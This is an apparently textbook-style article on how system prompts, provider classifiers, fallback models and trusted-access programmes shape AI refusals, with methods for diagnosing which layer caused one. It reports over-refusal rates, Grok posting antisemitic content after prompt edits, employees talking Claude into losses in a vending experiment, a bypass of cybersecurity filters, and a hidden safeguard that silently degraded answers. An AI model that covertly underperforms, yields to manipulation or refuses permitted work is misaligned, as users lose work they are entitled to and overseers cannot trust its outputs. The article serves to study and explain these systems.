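OpenAI also has a rule against reproducing lyrics, but places it at root level, where no prompt can override it. In Claude's app, at least part of the restriction is in the system prompt. API calls to Claude don't include that text, although Claude's training may well lead it to decline anyway.

Other changes adjust how much of an answer Claude gives. The Fable 5.1 prompt tells it to share life-saving information about illegal drugs, such as signs of an overdose, but to decline to give specific doses and direct people to harm-reduction websites. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 tells Claude to give no precise diet or exercise figures for the rest of the conversation. Such a user who asks about calories would get general support but no numbers, even if the model knows them.

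A prompt can also prevent a refusal. Another new line in the Opus 4.7 prompt tells Claude to check for a suitable tool before claiming that it has no access to a file, a calendar or the user's location.

*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists several instructions that Anthropic dropped, including those to avoid describing actions between asterisks and to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumes that the new model no longer had these habits. If so, training had made the instructions unnecessary, though perhaps only for that model, since the Fable 5.1 prompt bans the three words again.

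Anthropic also removed a line stating that Donald Trump is the current president. Opus 4.6 was prone to deny this because its training data contained many corrections of Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The reliable knowledge cutoff for Opus 4.7 is January 2026, a year after the inauguration, so its newer training data could make the line unnecessary.

A prompt can supply a missing fact like this one, but not necessarily a missing skill. In an earlier system prompt, Anthropic instructed Claude to restate every constraint of a classic puzzle before answering, so that it would not get altered versions wrong. Anthropic removed this instruction for Claude 4. Willison gave Claude Sonnet 4 a riddle altered so that it already contained the answer, and the model got it wrong both in the app and over the API. Restoring the old instruction to the system prompt didn't help.

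### Grok in May and July 2025

Edits to a system prompt can change a model's public behaviour within hours. In May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for the X account that uses Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to answer posts. The account soon began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI called the change unauthorised and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

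In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic tropes and calling itself MechaHitler. Willison first suspected the published prompt's instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A later explanation on Grok's account attributed the posts to different lines, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI had not included those lines in the prompts it published.

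xAI released Grok 4 within days of this episode, and it had related faults. When users asked its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's. xAI responded by editing the prompts again. It told the model to form its own view independently of Musk and xAI, and not to trust outside sources about its identity. It later added the words "even when asked" to one of these instructions, presumably because the first wording had left a gap.

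The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a prompt edit could not be the whole explanation, because small edits don't make other companies' models racist. Willison agreed that even if the edit had unlocked the behaviour, xAI must have taken a much looser approach to model safety than other providers. Both causes can be real. The behaviour appeared when it did because of the edit to s, which could have such a large effect because of the weights θ.

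If a developer uses a system prompt to make a loosely tuned model more cautious, the caution lasts only as long as the instruction stays in the prompt. The next person to edit the prompt may remove the instruction without realising what it did.

### What a developer can change

A developer using the API can leave the system prompt empty. This removes the developer's restrictions and, with Claude, also avoids those in the Claude app's system prompt. The model's trained defaults still apply, as does any prompt the provider adds.

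An empty system prompt can lead to more cautious answers than a well-written one. An OpenAI model then follows its default for regulated advice, so a customer who asks whether to have the flu vaccine in September or October may get a list of considerations and a suggestion to consult a professional. That is of little use on a pharmacy's website. The rule is at developer level, so the pharmacy can override it but the customer can't. In its prompt, the pharmacy could explain that the assistant works for a licensed pharmacy, and instruct it to recommend a month based on the attached leaflet and refer pregnant customers to a pharmacist.

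The pharmacy can also tell customers what it has restricted. By default, OpenAI's models should keep the text of developer messages private and should neither confirm nor deny that confidential instructions exist. A customer who asks why the assistant won't discuss vaccines may therefore get no explanation. OpenAI encourages developers to mark which parts of a prompt the model may share. In one of its examples, a store's assistant may tell customers that it can't authorise refunds but may not repeat its instructions about tone. Anthropic's app prompt for Claude 4 told the model not to say why it was declining, since this "comes across as preachy and annoying".

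Even without special permission, OpenAI's models should translate, summarise or classify restricted material that the user supplies, as long as they add nothing harmful to it. A company that moderates a forum can therefore ask a model to label hateful posts, even though the model should refuse to write one.

Other refusals remain no matter what the developer writes. No message can override a root rule, even if it gives a good reason. For example, OpenAI's rule against detailed instructions for making dangerous substances also applies to historical and educational questions. A model can't check whether a prompt that mentions a licensed laboratory really comes from one, so if good reasons created exceptions, anyone could get around the rule by claiming to have a good reason. Only OpenAI can change system-level rules, though it can do so without retraining the model. In October 2025 it was still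 exploring how to let developers and users generate erotica in age-appropriate contexts.

A model may also refuse something that the published rules allow. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company repeated this when it released the October 2026 version. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind a change to the rules or accidentally teach something inconsistent with them. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may generalise from it in unintended ways. If the pharmacy has clearly overridden the default about medical advice and the model still sends every customer to a doctor, rewriting the prompt again may not help, but switching to a different model might.

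### How often models follow the ranking

Scores on tests of conflicting instructions vary widely. IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, includes tasks in which a lower-ranked instruction contradicts a higher-ranked one. The best open-weight model tested resolved only 48% of these conflicts correctly. In 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-5 mini averaged 84.1% on 16 tests of the instruction hierarchy, and 94.1% after further reinforcement learning on a set of conflicts called IH-Challenge. The two studies used different models and tests, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure progress from 2025 to 2026. The improvement within the OpenAI study is better evidence that training can make models follow the hierarchy more reliably.

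Even a model with the highest of these scores would fail many times in a busy product. If 1,000 customers a day asked the pharmacy's assistant for something its prompt forbids, and the model followed the prompt 94.1% of the time, 59 of them would get it. The true number would probably be lower, because such tests include deliberate attacks and most customers aren't trying to trick the assistant. Few customers will ask for something forbidden, so a developer who tries ten ordinary questions may not see a failure.

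People can get a model to override its system prompt or reveal it, and the model may fail to follow an instruction to keep the prompt private. The prompt should therefore contain no secrets and should never be the only safeguard against a serious mistake. A password or an unpublished discount code belongs in the pharmacy's own software, which can check a customer's entitlement and send the model only the result.

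Limits written only in a system prompt can fail. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small vending business in Anthropic's office and set its prices. The system prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Employees talked the model into handing out many discount codes. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A few lines of code that rejected any price below cost would have prevented those losses, however persuasive the customers were.

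## Filters and access rules outside the model

A provider's filters run outside the model, so customers cannot argue with them. Because a filter has to judge what a text means, it is usually a second, smaller model, called a classifier, which makes mistakes of its own.

### What a filter reads

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds a filter. Anthropic writes rules that separate allowed from blocked content, develops training data from the rules and trains a classifier on that data. To change what the filter blocks, the company rewrites the rules and retrains the classifier, without changing the main model. One rewrite of the biology rules took several weeks.

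A filter can read the request before the main model starts to write. Stopping a harmful answer at this point takes the least compute, but the filter may not be able to tell from the latest message alone whether the answer would be harmful. "Now do the next step" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the earlier messages, so the filter needs to read the whole conversation.

A filter can also read the main model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so a small classifier that uses them adds little computation. Such a filter might keep working after fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, as the classifier in Cao and colleagues' experiments did. Only whoever runs the model can build one, because an API returns text without the activations.

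A filter that reads the answer has more information than one that reads only the prompt, but in a streaming product it has to run before the answer is complete. The filter computes f_out(s, x, y₁…y_k) repeatedly as k grows, where y₁…y_k are the first k tokens of the answer, and the service stops the stream the first time the result is 0. If an answer about a virus begins with history and reaches a laboratory method at token 400, the user may already have read the first 399 tokens. A service can hold text back until the filter has checked it, but this makes every customer wait longer.

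Some misuse is visible only across many requests that each look harmless, so a provider has to store requests to find it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. After customers raised concerns, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic let eligible customers use the model with no data retention until the system was ready.

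### What happens after a filter fires

A filter that finds nothing wrong lets the text pass unchanged. If it does find something, the service can block the text, delay it while someone reviews the account, or send the request to another model. Anthropic mostly does the last of these, with fallback, which adds a term to the earlier formula. If φ stands for the fallback model's weights, and we leave out the output filter and any filter on the fallback model, then

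P(y released) = f_in(s, x) · p_θ(y | s, x) + [1 − f_in(s, x)] · p_φ(y | s, x)

When the filter blocks a request, the probability of a good answer now depends on what the other model can do, instead of dropping to zero.

A filter can also trigger partway through the first model's answer. If Anthropic's API is streaming the answer, the fallback model continues from the text already sent, so a customer may read one answer written by two models. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and the fallback model starts again. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, so even harmless follow-up questions may get the weaker model's answers.

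### Missed harm and false refusals

A classifier's output is usually a score, which the provider turns into a decision by choosing a threshold. Suppose the score q is the probability that a request is harmful, and that the filter blocks every request with q above a threshold t. Let H be the cost of letting a harmful request through and F the cost of refusing a harmless one. Passing a request costs qH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)F. Blocking is cheaper when

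q > F / (F + H)

If a provider considers a missed harmful request 999 times as bad as a false refusal, it should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

The effect on ordinary users depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter with a high threshold might catch 90 of them and wrongly block 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 requests. With a lower threshold, it might catch 99 and wrongly block 1%, or about 10,000. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests to stop nine more harmful ones, or about 1,000 for each extra harmful one caught. About 99% of the requests blocked at the lower threshold are harmless, even though the filter classifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones correctly.

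Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the company's filters block on purpose. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify because it lowers F, the harm from a false refusal. A customer whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets an answer, perhaps one nearly as good. If fallback cuts F to a tenth, the best threshold also falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, so the provider should block more.

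Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the provider needs a classifier that separates the two groups better. A fall in the number of blocks is not enough to tell which change the provider made.

### One model under two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones. Because the products share the same weights, their differences come mainly from the filters.

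When one of these filters fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the service told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate per request was probably much lower, since a session can contain many requests. If a session has 20 requests and each has the same independent chance p of triggering a filter, then 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26%, or about one request in 390. The rate also varied widely between users. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests related to biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could get the weaker model in nearly every session, while a novelist might never trigger a filter.

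The filters worked as Anthropic intended in tests of offensive hacking. Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks when fallback was switched off and nobody tried to evade the filters. The filters also reduced performance on ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Anthropic reported scores of 60.9% for the next version of Mythos and 55.8% for the next version of Fable. The filters sent some of Fable's tasks to Opus models, which probably explains most of the difference, although some of it could be chance.

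Anthropic used an example to explain why its biology filter is so broad. It asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, without specific training. Gene therapies use such viruses to deliver genes, so the skill could help develop treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter can identify this kind of task far more easily than the requester's purpose.

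### Five months of adjustments

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier, the first big adjustment after launch, increased false refusals by wrongly flagging more requests during routine coding and debugging.

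In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology filter's rules with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses. In the company's tests, the new classifier caused about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The change let Fable 5 answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the overblocking had by then become a running joke, and that some users had complained of sessions stopping in the middle of a task. A pharmacy customer's question about flu strains might well have gone to Opus 4.8 under the June filter, but would more likely have stayed with Fable 5 under the August one.

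Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Live vaccines show the difficulty, because making one requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

Anthropic published how much fallbacks fell with the new classifier, but not how many harmful requests the classifier misses. It said only that it had checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one did.

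Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. The drop was partly due to a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs still went to Opus models.

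Anthropic announced the next versions on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and both again share one underlying model. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of the company's products. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two fields accounted for all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

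Multiplying the successive reductions suggests that biology blocks fell to 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.6), and cybersecurity blocks to 16% of their level just before Fable 5.1 (0.4 × 0.4). These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured different things each time. In August it described the 85% as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September as a reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic considers the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as robust as those on Fable 5.1. They still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

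### The dispute over invisible safeguards

At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard that users could not see. Its system card, a 319-page document about safety tests, described measures against requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing training infrastructure or AI chips. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but less effectively, without falling back to another model or notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quoted the passage on launch day.

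The card named three methods Anthropic could use: modifying the prompt, applying a steering vector, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. A steering vector adds a chosen direction to the model's activations; Joad and colleagues used a similar technique to make models refuse more. In each case the filter lets the request through, and the program receives what looks like an ordinary answer. In the earlier notation, the service replaces p_θ(y | s, x) with p_θ′(y | s′, x), where s′ is an altered prompt and θ′ an altered set of weights, or adds a vector to the activations.

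Anthropic's terms of service already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models. According to the card, a technical safeguard would avoid speeding up those most willing to break the terms. The company also cited national security in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), saying it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips and erode the lead of the United States and its allies.

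Ready, who runs a small travel app, raised a practical objection. Ready has trained two models for the app, one to represent text as numbers and one to rank search results. Many ordinary companies now do similar work, and the card did not clearly distinguish it from frontier development. If Claude gives such a company bad advice, the company can't tell whether the cause is a model error, a problem with no solution or a hidden policy. It might spend days looking for a mistake in its own code.

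Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected would be higher than 0.03%. It would be at least 30% if they sent only an average amount of traffic, but they probably sent much more, which would lower the share. Users had no way to check the estimate, because a false positive looked the same as a poor answer.

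Some critics accepted Anthropic's other filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the visible ones as frustrating and apparently very sensitive, but said Anthropic was entitled to use them, and called the hidden safeguard the damaging part of the story. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that to slow AI self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and give everyone else access.

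Anthropic announced the reversal on June 10, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company apologised and explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives. By this reasoning, a visible safeguard must either be released later or flag more harmless work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes the change in a revision dated June 11.

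Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Later evidence suggests that visibility had only modest drawbacks. By September, Anthropic listed this category among those with low volumes of false positives, although it gave no numbers. A developer who sees a false positive can try another model or complain, but would not have known about it under the hidden version.

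### What a block looks like to a program

A blocked request to Claude returns `stop_reason: "refusal"` with status code 200, which means success. If the block came before any output, the content field is empty. The `stop_details` field can contain one of five categories.

| Category | What the request appears to involve |
|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with cyber harm, such as writing malware or exploits |
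| `bio` | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing a competing AI model |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Reproducing the model's internal reasoning in its answer |
| `general_harms` | Another area covered by the usage policy |

The category is null when the block fits none of these. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `general_harms`. A typical trigger for `reasoning_extraction` is a prompt that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers.

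If another model answers after a block, the response includes that model's name and marks the point where it took over. The stop reason is then usually the normal one, because the fallback model finished its answer, so a program that checks only for `"refusal"` would miss the block.

When OpenAI blocks use of its specialised cybersecurity models, it returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company monitors traffic for suspicious activity and may temporarily revoke access once the activity passes certain thresholds. A harmless request may therefore receive the error because of what the account sent earlier. Either one end user or the whole organisation may lose access, depending on whether the developer sends user identifiers. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

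For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, and in a streaming response the error can arrive partway through the answer. OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats these customers differently. A likely reason is that it can't store their traffic and review it later, so it has to make more decisions while a request is in progress.

### Filters that developers can adjust

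Google's adjustable settings for hate speech, sexually explicit material and similar content let the developer decide part of this trade-off. In the terms used above, Google provides the classifier and the developer sets t. A reading app for children and an editing tool for crime novelists can then use the same model with different filters, since unsuitable passages are a bigger problem for children and false refusals are a bigger problem for novelists.

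Customers whom Google allows to turn off automatic blocking could apply their own rules to the harm scores, for example by sending borderline passages to a human editor. But because only Google can retrain the classifier, developers can only block fewer harmless passages by letting more harmful ones through, or the reverse.

The filters on an open-weight model depend on who hosts it. Fireworks AI's *Can safety filters or content restrictions be disabled on text generation models?* says that the company, which hosts models such as Llama and Mistral, adds no restrictions beyond those the models' creators trained into them. A refusal on this service should therefore come from the model's training or the developer's prompt. Fireworks AI also states that no API parameter or configuration can modify a model's original behaviour. That claim is too strong if it covers system prompts, which can lift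 many trained defaults, but the service has no switch that turns safety tuning off.

### Trusted access

Trusted access loosens restrictions only for customers the provider has checked, because a looser threshold for everyone would help attackers as much as security teams. The check lowers q, the probability in the threshold formula that a given request is harmful, so the provider can reasonably allow a request from a verified hospital researcher that it would block from an anonymous account.

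Anthropic has one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Each lifts restrictions only in its own field, so a vaccine researcher with access to Mythos 5.1 was still subject to the model's other safeguards. Pogorelec notes that Claude Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product with the narrower purpose of scanning code for vulnerabilities.

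In August 2026 OpenAI introduced two tiers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity scheme, with Blue for defensive work and Red for more advanced work such as exploit validation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. To get fewer refusals, a company using the API needs approval, a project setting and a value in each request.

To get approval, the company fills in a form and verifies its business through Persona, an identity-checking service. OpenAI then decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but normally not for Red. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval for either.

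The controls are off by default, even after a company is approved. An owner of the company's API organisation has to enable the approved tier for a specific project other than the default one. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises waiting up to about 15 minutes for the change to take effect. The company must then use an API key from that project.

Finally, each request to OpenAI's Responses API should set `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. The value `standard` keeps the usual safeguards, so a company can loosen the restrictions for one task and keep them for the next. The field doesn't change which model answers. Its effect depends on the model, as this shortened table from OpenAI's documentation shows.

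| Model | Without Daybreak | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
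| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The exception covers people with Blue access in an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red. For other Blue customers, upgrading from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol would bring back the standard refusals, even if their approval, project and request setting stayed the same.

Even a correct setup leaves many restrictions in place. OpenAI may refuse some higher-risk work, including under Red, and the model's own tuning can matter more than the filters. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced security requests even without its external safeguards. A team that needs exploits written would have to qualify for a model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

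The models that refuse least come with the most supervision. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The automated monitoring that produces the `cyber_policy` error applies to both. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a company normally has to list the internet addresses its requests will come from. If it uses zero data retention, which Daybreak approval doesn't include, it generally also has to set up additional safety processing.

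Daybreak also covers only a company's internal work on systems that it owns or has permission to test. The pharmacy chain's security staff could apply to use it to look for flaws in the chain's website, but they couldn't use it in the chain's customer assistant, because OpenAI bans it from customer-facing products. Customers who reach Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock still need OpenAI's permission.

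When an approved company gets a refusal, the cause may be a missing approval, an API key from the wrong project, the wrong model name or a policy that still applies under Daybreak. OpenAI warns that a refusal alone doesn't prove that the company lacks access.

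## Finding which layer caused a refusal

The wording of a refusal seldom identifies the layer that caused it. "I can't help with that" may result from safety tuning, the developer's system prompt or a prompt that the provider added. If asked for the reason, the model may give a plausible but wrong explanation, because it has no access to the filters and no reliable memory of its training. A developer can learn more by changing one part of the request at a time and comparing refusal rates.

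### Choosing questions and counting refusals

Test questions should be harmless, because several layers may restrict a harmful one and the developer then can't tell which layer caused the refusal. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues met this problem in *R1dacted* (2025), their study of political censorship in R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They found a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them. Many asked for something dangerous and merely had a Chinese setting.

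Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page has all 450 prompts from the test set that Kim and Kim used, including unsafe prompts that resemble the harmless ones. It also gives results for 81 models run without a system prompt. If a model answers questions like the head lice one there but refuses them in the pharmacy's product, the pharmacy's prompt is a likely cause.

Even 20 attempts at a question may be too few to reveal an occasional refusal. If a model refuses the question 5% of the time, the developer has a 36% chance of seeing no refusals (0.95²⁰). It takes about 60 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

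Testing on different dates can also distort a comparison. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to the same 542 biology prompts. Most scores barely changed between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A developer who had tested an old system prompt on that model in October and a new one in November could have wrongly credited the new wording for the increase. Alternating the two versions within the same hour avoids this.

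Small differences in wording can also affect refusals. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a 2025 post, describes a test on 100 harmless rewriting tasks, repeated three times with four models from Anthropic and Google. Adding the phrase in the title raised refusals in some of the models. A developer who adds an explanation to reassure the model is therefore making a second change, which may itself increase refusals.

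### Changing one thing at a time

The easiest check is to read the raw response, which the pharmacy should save before its own software alters anything. A stop code, a policy error or the name of a fallback model shows that a filter acted, but not which words in the request triggered it. The absence of these signals is weaker evidence that no filter acted, because a safeguard can be designed to leave no trace in the response, as one was in Anthropic's first plan for Fable 5. An empty reply can come from a block or from a reasoning model that reached its length limit before it began to answer.

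Suppose the raw response looks normal, and the model declines the flu question in 12 of 20 attempts. The pharmacy next sends the question without its system prompt. If the refusals stop, the prompt contributed to them, and the pharmacy can find the responsible line by deleting half the prompt, testing, and halving again. A 16-line prompt takes four rounds, or more if two lines cause refusals only in combination. The prompt may still not be the whole cause, because a differently tuned model might answer under the same instructions.

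If the refusals continue without the system prompt, the possible causes still include tuning, missing information, a prompt added by the provider and a filter that leaves no signal. Removing the prompt also restores trained defaults, such as OpenAI's on medical advice, so it helps to test a third version that says only that the model works for a licensed pharmacy and may discuss vaccines.

Suppose the model refuses 11 times in 20 without the prompt, which is no real change. The pharmacy restores the prompt and attaches this winter's leaflet, and the model now refuses only once in 20 attempts. The leaflet may have helped by supplying the missing strains or by giving the model an official document to work from. To find out which, the pharmacy can replace it with a hay fever leaflet of the same length. If refusals stay near 12, the strains mattered. If they fall here too, the model was probably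 hesitant about medical questions in general, which points to tuning. If the model had kept refusing with the flu leaflet in its context, missing information could not have been the reason.

Changing the language is a less precise test. If the assistant answers in English but refuses in Spanish, the cause may be thinner Spanish training data, safety tuning that covered Spanish less well, or a filter that misclassifies Spanish text. A stop signal can identify the filter, but nothing in an API response shows whether the cause is the data or the tuning. Waight and colleagues needed a separate training experiment to show that the data could produce the gap they had found between Chinese and English answers. Equal results in two languages don't rule out much either, because a refusal learned in one language may carry over to the other.

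The last comparison, between a base model and its tuned version, needs open weights. The developer runs both on one machine, with no filter and no system prompt. The base model gets an unfinished sentence to continue, such as "The 2026–27 flu vaccine protects against". If it completes the sentence correctly and the tuned version declines the matching question, something after pretraining caused the refusal. If the base model fails, the pretraining data may lack the answer, or the sentence may have been a poor prompt. Even if the base model refuses, tuning may have strengthened that tendency.

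Developers can't make this comparison with most closed models. They can try another company's model, but that changes the data, the tuning and the filters all at once. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the boundary between a closed model's weights and its external filters as "empirically opaque".

### The same model in an app and through an API

Comparing a provider's app with its API might get around this problem. If both run the same model, differences in their answers should come from prompts and filters. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Dual Standards* for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for GPT-5 in ChatGPT. They wrote 100 statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other subjects such as violence and drugs. They submitted each one once through the app and once through the API, from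 California, during one week in October 2025.

Judges then decided which answer in each pair was more moderated, counting warnings and evasions as well as refusals. Two of the authors judged together, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged separately. The researchers concluded that the apps consistently moderate more than the APIs.

McNemar's test can check this conclusion. It ignores the pairs in which both answers were equally moderated or neither was, because they don't favour either side. If the interface made no difference, each remaining pair would be as likely to fall on the app's side as on the API's, like the toss of a fair coin. With n such pairs, and m on the larger side, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

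p = 2 · Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed from k = m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. GPT-4o judged the Gemini app more moderated in 18 pairs and the API in 9. A fair coin tossed 27 times gives a split of 18 to 9 or worse about 12% of the time. Lipphardt and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the judges with one another, so the last column below is a fresh calculation from their counts.

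| Model | Judge | Neither moderated | Both equally | App more | API more | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Humans | 39 | 51 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | GPT-4o | 7 | 66 | 18 | 9 | 0.12 |
| Gemini | Claude | 13 | 39 | 42 | 6 | 0.0000001 |
| ChatGPT | Humans | 39 | 57 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 13 | 56 | 18 | 13 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT | Claude | 9 | 8 | 78 | 5 | below 0.001 |

Only Claude's verdicts show a statistically significant difference. All six rows lean the same way, but they aren't six independent confirmations, because each model's three judges read the same answers. The judges also disagreed about what counts as moderation. For ChatGPT, Claude's verdict matched the humans' in only 14% of pairs. About half of the sharpest disagreements were over whether to count a caution inside an otherwise full answer. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long in the app as through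 the API, which leaves more room for cautions, so a judge that counts every caution would see more moderation in the app.

A separate classifier, which read each answer on its own, marked more of the app's answers than the API's as moderated for ChatGPT (86% against 26%), but fewer for Gemini (78% against 89%). The paper counts the combined figures, 82% for the app and 58% for the API, as support for its headline finding, although the whole difference comes from ChatGPT. For Gemini, the classifier flagged only the API's answer in 15 pairs and only the app's in 4, a difference in the opposite direction from the headline finding (p ≈ 0.02).

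The chart with these figures also shows rates for the other judges, but these are sums of the same paired counts, so they aren't independent support for the paired results. For example, GPT-4o's rate of 75% for the Gemini API is the 66 pairs moderated equally plus the 9 in which the API was more moderated.

The study's design can't identify the cause of a difference, even where the difference is real. It included no harmless statements for comparison, so an app that writes more cautiously about everything would look the same as one that restricts sensitive subjects. The sentence "You are an expert at responding to statements" was in the system prompt through the API but in the user's message in the app. A model trained on an instruction hierarchy may treat the two differently, and the app probably had its own system prompt too. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether policy,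 technical constraints or something else produced the differences. Anthropic publishes most of the Claude app's system prompt, so someone could send that prompt through the API and see how much of any gap disappears.

The researchers had planned to use Gemini as a third AI judge, but Google's API blocked every request to rate moderation, with safety as the stated reason. The paper mentions this only in a side note, but it is the paper's clearest sign of a restriction imposed by a service.

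### Locations, languages and published scores

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a larger study also from 2026, the same group (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues) sent 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages to 15 models through connections in 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 replies. They separated hard moderation, which is a complete refusal, from soft moderation, which includes evasive answers, partial answers and misinformation.

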